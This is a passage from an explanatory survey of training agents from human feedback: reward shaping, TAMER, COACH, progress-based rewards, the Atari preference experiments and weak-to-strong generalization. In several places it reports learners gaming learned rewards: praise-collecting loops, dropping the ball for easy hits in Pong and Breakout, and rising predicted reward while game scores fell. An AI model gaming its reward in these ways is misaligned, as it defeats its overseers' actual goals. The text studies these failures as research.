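where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The potential must be 0 where the task ends, so the total depends only on where the learner started, and no route can increase it.

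If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it rises from −4 to 0. The four steps forward then earn 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, for a discounted total of 4. Pacing between the first two positions earns 1.3 and −0.6 alternately, also for a discounted total of 4. These rewards don't favour either policy, so which policy is better depends on a separate reward for reaching the goal. The extra rewards can still make learning faster, because the learner gets a signal at every step.

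This method, *potential-based shaping*, is useful when an instructor recognises success but judges progress badly. Suppose someone who cannot solve a Rubik's cube counts the squares in the right place and calls any increase progress. She will often be wrong. However, if the learner receives her counts as potentials and a separate reward for the solved cube, her mistakes may slow the search but cannot change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that extra rewards of any other form will change the best policy in some task.

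Plain labels of +1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back don't exactly fit the formula when γ is below 1. In the corridor, they equal the shaping reward minus 0.1 for every step left between the learner and the goal. This distance penalty makes walking (3.44) better than pacing (0.53) even without a reward at the goal.

### Where to put zero

An instructor who is slightly too generous can undo this. Suppose she adds 0.2 to every label, so that a step forward earns 1.2 and a step back costs 0.8. One step from the goal, the learner can enter and earn 1.2, or keep stepping back and forward again, which earns

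(−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.47.

Adding the same positive amount to every reward gives the learner extra reward for each moment the task continues. Reaching the goal ends that extra reward, so the learner stays out of the goal.

When failure ends the task, too much criticism can teach a learner to fail sooner. A learner driving a car might get −1 for every step it spends in the wrong lane, with a crash ending the drive. If it cannot find its way back to the correct lane, it loses fewer points by crashing than by driving on.

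In a task that never ends, the zero point of the reward scale doesn't matter. With γ at 0.9, adding 0.2 to every reward raises the return of every policy by 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so their order stays the same. Labels of 1 and 0 would therefore have worked as well as +1 and −1 for lane-keeping, as long as the drive went on indefinitely.

### TAMER: choosing what the trainer would praise now

A learner that ignores future rewards cannot fall into the pacing trap. In the corridor, it compares a reward of 1 for a step forward with 0 for a step back, goes forward each time and arrives. Adding 0.2 to both rewards does not change its choice.

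Knox and Stone (2008) built a learner on this principle in *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A trainer watches the learner and gives positive or negative feedback, and a model learns to predict the feedback H(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the discount factor γ set to 0.

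Knox and Stone justify having the learner consider only immediate feedback by assuming that the trainer has already taken an action's long-term consequences into account when she praises it. If so, her "good" means "best in the long run", and a learner that added up such judgements would count those consequences twice.

In one form of potential-based shaping, a learner that looks only one step ahead always chooses the best action. Suppose the only reward in the corridor is 1 for reaching the goal, and each state's potential is its true value under the best policy, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the four positions before the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and stepping back again earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15. The best action always earns 0 and a worse one always earns less, so the learner can choose the action with the highest immediate reward. TAMER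 in effect assumes that the trainer has already worked out these values.

This assumption is hard to meet for an instructor who cannot do the task. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car starts in a valley and must go back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. An instructor who judged by closeness to the top would give negative feedback when the car reversed, and a TAMER learner would then avoid a move it needs. A learner that received a reward only at the top could discover the move by itself. TAMER therefore requires the instructor to do the planning that the steering experiment left to the learner.

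Moment-by-moment judgement suits an instructor who understands the plan but lacks the skill to carry it out. Knox and Stone's examples are flying a helicopter in a simulator and controlling a robot with more joints than a simple interface can handle. They expect anyone who can judge the quality of the behaviour to be able to train such a machine. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) acknowledges the drawback that the trainer must "micromanage" the learner.

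### Which action was the praise for?

In Mountain Car, the learner chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had moved on to other actions by the time feedback arrived. TAMER divides the credit for each key press among recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses the key just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for her to have reacted to it. The credit is then assigned as follows:

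| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds ago | None | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30–0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The program describes each state and action by a list of features, mixes the lists in these proportions and predicts the feedback for the mixture. If the prediction was 0.2 and the trainer gave +1, the error is 0.8. Each feature's weight in the model then changes by

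step size × 0.8 × the feature's amount in the mixture.

When the trainer presses nothing, the model does not change, because she may have looked away or may be satisfied. The learner also doesn't need to explore by acting randomly, because if it keeps doing something wrong, she can scold it until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another.

### TAMER's results

The Tetris experiment was slower. The learner chose only where each falling piece would land, less than once a second, so trainers could judge every placement. The model used 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes. Nine people trained it, five well versed in AI and four without a background in computer science. After two practice runs, their learners cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. The fastest comparable method without a trainer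 had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines.

TAMER's advantage was that it learned quickly. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to get there and did not improve in the first hundred or more. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the learner could not get any better. They may have been right, since Knox and Stone attribute the learner's low peak to how it updated its model. Knox and Stone don't report how well the trainers played Tetris, so the experiment cannot show whether poor players make good trainers.

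In Mountain Car, 19 people trained learners with similar success. On average, these learners did better in their first five attempts than a conventional learner tuned to perform well over 20 attempts, and about as well after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal also taught a wheeled robot five ways of moving in relation to an object, such as approaching it or turning away. Knox was the only trainer. Sessions mostly failed when he and the robot had different information. If the object left the range of the tracking cameras, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position while Knox judged what he saw. His feedback then depended on something the model could not observe, so the model could no longer learn it. The researchers added an alarm that sounded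 whenever the system lost the object.

### More praise than blame

The corridor instructor who rewards steps forward and ignores steps back resembles most real trainers. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined the feedback of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or Mountain Car. Over the whole session, 45 of them gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines a game.

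Praise of this kind does no harm if the learner only looks one step ahead. To test learners that look further, Knox and Stone took the 19 models of trainers' feedback from Mountain Car and had new learners maximise the predicted feedback with different values of γ. When γ was 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within 400 steps. When γ was 0.99, 18 of them did. The learners collected more predicted praise as their driving got worse. The researchers watched five of the failed learners, and each one repeated roughly the same loop. They call such loops *positive circuits*.

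The trainers had trained a learner that looked one step ahead, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked further. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a learner in a 30-cell maze while it used one of five values of γ. Success again fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance, although each group had only seven to ten people. In 35 of the 42 resulting models, the learner could get a positive total reward by going round at least one loop. Some trainers noticed that something was wrong. One whose learner had γ at 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and only the punishment key worked.

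Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had asked whether the problem would disappear if the task never ended. In the corridor, it does disappear if the learner returns to the start after reaching the goal and keeps collecting rewards. Walking then earns 1 at every step, a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, more than any kind of pacing can earn.

When Knox and Stone changed the maze in this way, with 107 trainers, success was about equally high for every γ below 1. Learners that looked far ahead, with γ at 0.99, had also learned more than the usual route. Of the 19 that reliably reached the goal, 18 could also reach it from all ten test positions off that route, and 9 found another way when the researchers blocked it. Only 1 of the 14 successful learners with γ at 0.9 found another way, and none did with γ at 0 or 0.7.

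This matters for an instructor who cannot do the task, because a learner that has only a record of which moves she praised cannot find a better route than the one she had in mind. But the maze was small enough for the learner to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move. In a larger task it would have to concentrate on the values of nearby states. When Knox and Stone tested a learner that did this in the same maze, it took an average of 272 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the original. They suspect praise was again responsible, because it made places the learner had visited look better than places it hadn't.

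### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner got better, and they chose a model that could follow such changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before.

Participants in an online experiment were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through forbidden cells. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (the harshest punishment) and 50 (the greatest reward). In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, others saw a dog that took a safe detour, and the rest saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every participant saw a dog take the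 same safe detour. The table gives each group's feedback on the first step of that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Change in the third round | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | 9.8 |
| Detour | None | −18.3 |
| Good | Deterioration | −10.8 |

The same step therefore received praise from people who saw it as an improvement and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an *advantage*, the difference between the value of an action and the value of the learner's usual behaviour:

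A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose walking through the forbidden cells is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour's advantage is 5 − 0 = 5 for a dog that always walks through the forbidden cells, and 5 − 10 = −5 for a dog that always takes the shortest safe route. A trainer who follows this rule will therefore praise the detour while the dog still walks through the forbidden cells and criticise it once the dog has learned the shortest safe route, even though her goal hasn't changed.

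The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence for the formula. Under the formula, a dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for taking it again, but it got the lowest average. The difference between −18.3 and −10.8 was not statistically significant. The dogs followed a fixed script, so people who had seen the detour twice may have been punishing the dog for ignoring their earlier feedback. The researchers had also told participants in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have encouraged them to judge by comparison.

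MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback as an advantage. It has no reward model and changes the policy directly. If π(s, a) is the probability of the action and θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, each piece of feedback f changes them by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a),

where α is the step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing the settings raises the action's probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy alone. If the feedback really equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve. Trainers cannot see the policy, however, and have to estimate it by watching the learner.

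In the preprint of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues describe how the difference from TAMER showed up on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving a rapid burst of rewards that added up to a large one. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they gave it a single reward, it moved forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

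COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes. For one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a large reward at the end. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH allowed about 0.2 seconds for the trainer to react. After an ordinary reward, decisions made a second earlier than that still received about a fifth of full credit. After the large reward, even decisions made a minute earlier received over 80 per cent, so it reinforced the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer taught in parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit COACH, so the comparison doesn't show how well other people would do.

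If a reward model takes only the state as input, as in the steering experiment, feedback that changes with the learner gives it conflicting labels for the same state. This can happen even when the instructor consistently rewards improvement, because the model has no record of what she is comparing each step with. The steering instructor largely avoided this problem by labelling only the car's position.

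### Asking for progress directly

Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by asking people how far the task has advanced. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve that is higher wherever the robot is closer to finishing. A reward model learns mainly from how the curve ranks the frames within each recording, so it doesn't matter much if one person draws higher curves than another. The model then assigns rewards to a large archive of recordings, including ones from other tasks, and a new policy learns from the archive. The researchers taught a real robot arm three tasks this way, including stacking objects and handling cloth.

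A sketch gives the level of progress at each moment, and a learner that adds up these levels can get stuck again. Suppose the reward after each step in the corridor is the fraction of the distance covered so far. If the task ends at the goal, walking there earns about 2.0, while stopping three quarters of the way and staying put earns about 6.8. If the learner instead keeps receiving 1 at every step after it arrives, walking to the goal earns about 8.6 and is the best choice. The level of progress therefore works as a reward if the learner keeps receiving it after finishing the task. Otherwise, the reward should be the change in level, as in potential-based shaping.

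People can also mark the changes themselves. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson and colleagues, also at DeepMind, recorded people giving instructions to a simulated figure in a three-dimensional world. Annotators marked the moments when the figure moved towards or away from its goal. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks using a version of the Bradley–Terry model, treating a mark of progress as a preference for the later moment over an earlier one in the same recording. The figure had first learned by imitating people. Training it on the model's rewards improved it on all their measures, including the judgements of people who interacted with it live.

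These projects show that progress judgements can train a machine, but they weren't designed to compare progress with other kinds of feedback. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 76 people online and 40 in a public place what percentage of a task was complete. The answers reflected whether the task had succeeded, how much of it was done, and which behaviour was useless but harmless. They were probably more consistent from person to person than other feedback, and giving them took no extra time or effort.

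The participants in the public place also controlled a robot that added toppings to ice cream. Many did it badly, partly because the robot was hard to steer and partly because they were trying things out, so the study is unusually relevant to an instructor who performs poorly. However, the task is easy to judge because anyone can see how many toppings are missing.

More recent work often uses *vision-language models*, which are trained on images and text, as judges. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2025), Ma, Hejna and colleagues asked such a model to estimate how complete a task was in each frame of a video. The model did poorly when it received the frames in order, because neighbouring frames are so similar. When the researchers shuffled the frames, it had to judge each one by its content, and its estimates improved considerably. It produced useful estimates for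 more than 300 real robot tasks without any training on them.

A model that has seen only successful attempts risks producing steadily rising estimates, because progress in those attempts nearly always increases with time. *ReWiND* (2025) counters this by playing parts of successful recordings backwards during training, so that the model also sees progress being lost. *SARM* (2025) addresses tasks such as folding a T-shirt, where one person may spend much longer on a stage than another, which makes elapsed time a poor measure of progress. Its training recordings are marked with where each stage begins and ends, and its model predicts both the stage and the progress within it. A robot that learned mainly from the stretches this model rated as productive folded flattened shirts successfully 83 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for plain imitation. Both methods learn what progress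 looks like from successful demonstrations, so somebody still has to be able to do the task, or one much like it.

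## Can the learner become better than its instructor?

The steering learner scored higher than the driving it had copied, but that driving was easy to beat because it ignored the lanes. In a stricter test, the instructor attempts the task herself and is scored by the same rule as the learner. Computer games suit this test because they keep score.

If the learner outperforms its instructor, there are at least two possible reasons. The instructor may judge better than she performs, so her labels are right where her own attempts would have failed. Or her labels may contain scattered mistakes that the learner averages out, because most similar cases are labeled correctly.

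The learner may also have had the ability before training. Suppose someone with shaky school French marks a few hundred sentences as correct or incorrect, and a language model trains on her marks. If the model has already learned French from millions of pages, her marks may only need to show that the task is about grammar.

| Source of the lead | What it requires | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
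| Better judgement | Her labels are more accurate than her own attempts | Score both |
| Averaging | Her labelling errors are scattered, not systematic | See whether the learner is right about cases she mislabelled |
| Existing ability | The learner gained the skill before she taught it | Repeat the training with a learner that lacks this background |

The instructor's better judgement lets the learner surpass only her performance. Averaging and the learner's existing ability can also help it surpass her judgement, so they matter most when she judges poorly.

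### Fifteen minutes of bowling

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest comparison between trainers and their own learners. It extends TAMER, whose learner takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback, to the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The maximum score is 270, and reinforcement learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 after training that could take days.

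The learner saw the two latest screen images, which together contain 51,200 pixel values. A trainer gives only about 1,000 feedback signals in 15 minutes, too few to teach a large network to interpret images from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network in advance. An *encoder* compressed the images to 100 numbers, and a *decoder* tried to rebuild the images from those numbers. Training minimised

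‖s − decoder(encoder(s))‖²,

averaged over many screens s, so the 100 numbers had to preserve what was on the screen. The screens came from random play, which means that the encoder learned nothing about good bowling. Its settings then stayed fixed, and only a small network on top of it learned to predict the trainer's feedback.

They also used each feedback signal more than once. The program kept all past feedback in a buffer, along with the actions it might refer to (those taken between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier). It updated the model whenever new feedback arrived, and also every ten steps with examples from the buffer. Trainers typically gave a signal only once every 25 steps.

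Nine people each played two complete games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh learner for 15 minutes. For comparison, five people trained the original TAMER on the same images.

| Deep TAMER compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| The trainers' average score | Higher after about 7 minutes of training |
| Each learner's own trainer | At least as good in all nine cases, better in six |
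| A professional game tester | Higher on average after 15 minutes |
| The original TAMER | TAMER learned no useful policy in 15 minutes |
| Double deep Q-learning and A3C, another reinforcement learning method | Neither learned a useful policy in 15 minutes, or even with 50 to 100 million steps |

So most of these learners became better than their instructors. But two games are a small sample of a trainer's bowling, and they were also the trainers' introduction to the game. Some trainers might have caught up with an afternoon's practice. The size of each lead is also hard to judge, because Warnell and colleagues present the scores as graphs and the learners' scores fluctuated during training.

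The learner had a different advantage over the reinforcement learning methods, because its trainers could comment on every movement. Those methods had only the game's score to learn from, which Warnell and colleagues think was too infrequent a signal.

The learner started with no bowling skill and did not plan ahead, so its lead over the trainers had to come from their feedback. The most plausible explanation is that the trainers judged bowling better than they played it, because a trainer can see which balls knock down the pins even if she often mistimes her own. Averaging over many pieces of feedback may also have cancelled out some mistakes, but nobody checked how much of the feedback was wrong.

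### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2018) combined demonstrations with choices between clips. The learner first copied an expert game tester, then practised for 50 million steps with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 choices between 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program made the choices using the game's true score. In others, contractors made them and were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips.

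The scores in the table for learning from choices come from runs where the program made the choices and the researchers added automatic choices that favoured the tester's play. The last column compares contractors with the program in runs without the automatic choices.

| Game | Tester's average | Learning from the program's choices | Learning from the true score | Contractors' choices against the program's |
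|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Similar |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Clearly worse |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Similar |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Similar |
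| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Similar |

Ibarz and colleagues list two games, Enduro and Pong, in which the learner surpassed the tester. In Enduro, it did so under every training condition, including with the contractors' choices. The Pong score of 19 came from training with the program's choices, and the contractors' choices gave clearly worse results. They leave Breakout off the list without explaining why, although the learner's score of 85 is well above the tester's average. The learner's Breakout scores did, however, vary greatly from run to run.

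In the other six games, the learner stayed far below the tester. In five of them, the same kind of learner also fell short of the tester when it had the true score at every step, so the choices were not the only obstacle. In Hero, the learner beat the tester when it had the true score, but not when it learned from the choices.

We can learn less about instructors from these results than from Deep TAMER's, because the person who played was not one of the people who judged the clips. The contractors' own scores are missing, so we don't know whether the learner outplayed them. The tester was also weak at the two games in which the learner surpassed him. His average score of −8 in Pong means he lost by eight points on average. A weak player can still judge Pong, because it is easy to see who missed the ball.

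The experiment provides evidence that the learner can average out an instructor's random mistakes. The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of the pairs. When the program made random mistakes at similar rates, the learner's score hardly changed in most games, though it fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

Averaging could not correct a consistent misunderstanding. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learner could earn reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the learner became passive. Beamrider was the only game in which human choices worked better than the program's, probably because the contractors also encouraged useful steps towards a higher score.

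In Enduro, learners that had never seen the tester play scored about 1,600, more than those that had started by copying him, so existing ability doesn't account for the lead.

A learner can also appear to outperform its instructor on the learned reward without being better at the task. Ibarz and colleagues trained new learners on finished reward models that were no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score fell. They saw this mismatch persist only when people had stopped giving feedback. People who kept judging the learner's latest behaviour could mark each new way of exploiting the reward model as bad.

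### Weak labels for a stronger model

Existing ability matters much more for large language models, which learn a great deal from text (*pre-training*) before anyone trains them for a particular task (*fine-tuning*). Burns and colleagues used fine-tuning to study *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels does better than the weaker model.

Before the small model, the supervisor, labelled anything for the large one, the student, they fine-tuned it on correct labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call its *ceiling*. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

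share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small supervisor answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the large model answers 90 per cent correctly when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75 per cent when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half, of the gap between those two scores. At 63 per cent it would have recovered a tenth. The share is zero if the large model only matches the supervisor, and negative if it does worse.

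In this design, the supervisor's labels are its own answers to the task, so it judges exactly as well as it performs. If the learner outperforms the supervisor, it must do so by averaging over those labels, by using ability it already had, or both.

| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | An improvement that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
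| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT (predicting which reply people prefer) | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the conversations without their ratings added about 10 to 20% |

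The *confidence loss* in the first row encourages the student to commit to its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree. It had little effect or hurt performance on some benchmarks, including ones where the supervisor and student were close in size.

The poor result for reward modelling matters most for an instructor who teaches by judging, because her judgements train a reward model. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may not represent human preferences between replies in a form that is easy to elicit. They measured only how well the reward models predicted preferences and did not train a policy with them, so we can't infer from this result how well a learner would behave after practising with such a reward.

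One test supports the idea that weak labels bring out existing ability. A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that predicts the answer from a network's internal activity. On the original large model, a probe trained with correct labels was 72 per cent accurate, compared with 82 per cent for full fine-tuning on correct labels. After the large model was trained on weak labels, a probe reached 78 per cent. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the network, even though many of those labels were wrong.

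But the students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and they started to fit the errors before finishing one pass through the training examples. Larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students did, although they should have been better able to memorise its answers.

### Why a student might not copy the mistakes

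A student will ignore a supervisor's mistakes if it cannot fit them without getting other labels wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a crude rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

A student that only weighs individual words can match these labels perfectly by giving weight only to the two words. It then repeats the rule's mistakes and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. A student built on a pre-trained model of sentence meaning does better than the rule and can classify the unlabelled reviews. To this student, a wrongly labelled review closely resembles many correctly labelled ones, so it would have to misclassify those to match the wrong label. Lang and colleagues assume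 that the supervisor is right more than half the time in each class. If it mislabelled most reviews in one class, similar reviews would support the error.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the student's improvement by its *misfit*, the average squared difference between its answers and the supervisor's. For tasks with numerical answers they prove that

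student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth.

Take two images of a car in the correct lane, one of them in shadow. The true score for both is 1, but the supervisor gives the first 1 and the shadowed one 0.4. Suppose the student represents the two images identically, so it must give them the same score. The closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 0.7 for both. The three quantities are then:

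- supervisor's error: (0² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.18
- misfit: (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09
- student's error: (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09

The student has halved the error without seeing a correct label. It did this by averaging the two labels, which it could do only because it already represented the images as similar. Averaging and existing ability both contribute here, so they are hard to separate in an experiment.

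The proof treats each set of answers as a point and uses an extension of Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the point closest to the supervisor among all those it can represent. If the truth is also one of those points, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth. This requires the set of possible students to be *convex*, which means any mixture of two possible students is also a possible student. The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer of a network.

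The misfit between student and supervisor can be calculated without correct labels, so under these conditions it gives a guaranteed minimum improvement in advance. It is not a useful guide if the student cannot represent the truth. For example, a student that gives every image a score of 0 disagrees strongly with its supervisor but has learned nothing. A student that matches every one of the supervisor's labels has a misfit of zero, so it has no guaranteed improvement.

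*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) remove the convexity requirement. They find that a student is more likely to beat its supervisor if it comes close to the supervisor's *posterior mean*, roughly an average over the answers the supervisor might have given. This is a more formal version of averaging out errors.

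### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later research attributes more of the student's improvement to pre-training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the supervisor teaches an easy, specialised skill to a student that already has harder skills the supervisor cannot learn. The student becomes better than its supervisor by combining the easy skill with the harder ones. Training for too long on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the harder skills, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that stopping early improved results.

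Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward models directly. They assume that pre-training has narrowed a task to a small set of relevant features without identifying the exact combination. They prove that a weak supervisor's labels can then lead the student to that combination while largely preserving its other skills. The number of examples needed depends on the size of this set, not the size of the whole input. However, the supervisor's errors limit how accurate the student can become. Their experiments used only artificial data, so they don't explain why real reward models recovered so little of the gap.

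*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of pre-training. The students were hundreds of saved stages from the pre-training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early stages failed to surpass their supervisors, but after a fairly abrupt change later in pre-training, they succeeded. This is the check for existing ability in the table of explanations, and the result is strong evidence that existing ability matters for language models.

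Yao and colleagues also explain why the improvement stops. Let D be the distance between the student's settings and the ideal ones, in a simplified model with a single direction to learn. Near the ideal, training on weak labels pulls the student towards it with a strength of at least

μD² − φD = D(μD − φ).

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student, and φ limits how far the supervisor's systematic errors can distort that pull. The expression is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the student is guaranteed to keep approaching the ideal only until D falls to 0.2. More labels from the same supervisor would not change this limit.

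The result applies only to students that start reasonably close to the ideal. In Yao and colleagues' model, a student with random settings starts too far away to learn more than almost nothing on hard tasks, even from correct labels. They acknowledge that other theoretical models allow weak-to-strong generalization without pre-training, so their claim is about language models, not every possible learner.

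Large models can also memorise errors in their training labels. In *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a language model with about seven billion adjustable settings trained on reading questions, some with deliberately reversed labels. It tended to fit the reversed labels, except when 40 to 60 per cent of the labels were wrong. This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied their supervisors less, but the experiments differed. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the training examples, and their errors came from reversing labels, not from the limited ability of a smaller model.

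### Where the comparison with a human instructor breaks down

Unlike a weak model, the bad driver can give labels that are much better than her driving. Her learner also had no lane-keeping ability for those labels to bring out. Weak-to-strong results give little reason to expect a learner that starts without the relevant ability to correct its instructor's systematic errors.

Pre-training gives a language model relevant ability, but it may also make human mistakes easy to copy. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so future models may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong. The student models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting the errors of the small models that supervised them, so the experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be with human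 supervisors.

Their students' pre-training data may also have contained some of the answers. Simple science questions, for example, probably appear there in some form, whereas nobody has written down the answers to tasks beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test with images. The strong models had learned from pictures without labels, and an older image classifier, AlexNet, supplied the weak labels. The students still recovered between about 40 and 60 per cent of the gap, so weak labels can bring out abilities that were not demonstrated in pre-training. AlexNet's mistakes may still be quite unlike a person's, so Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which people label examples from fields outside their expertise.

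## When are the instructor's rewards enough?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv asked for reward signals that are coherent and learnable. An engineer can train a reward model on such signals, but the learner can still fail afterwards. The contractors who punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge probably gave coherent, learnable rewards, yet the learner became passive. A fuller list has six conditions, each of which can be checked at least roughly.

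| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| One reward function fits the instructor's judgements | Show her some cases twice and count how often her answer changes |
| The learner observes what she judges by | Have her judge from the learner's own inputs and see whether her labels change |
| The reward model stays accurate where the improving learner goes | Have her label fresh samples of its latest behaviour |
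| The highest-scoring behaviour really is good | Have her examine the attempts with the highest learned reward |
| The learner reaches states where progress shows | Measure how much the rewards vary during its own practice |
| Early mistakes are affordable | Estimate how many accidents practice will cause and what each one costs |

Most of these conditions were easy to meet in the steering task. The lane was visible in the images, crashes in the game were harmless, and the imitation policy already drove in the designated lane about a quarter of the time, so the instructor could give both good and bad labels from the start. It is less clear whether the reward model stayed accurate during later practice and whether the highest-scoring driving was good, because the instructor never labelled the trained learner's driving.

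### Random mistakes

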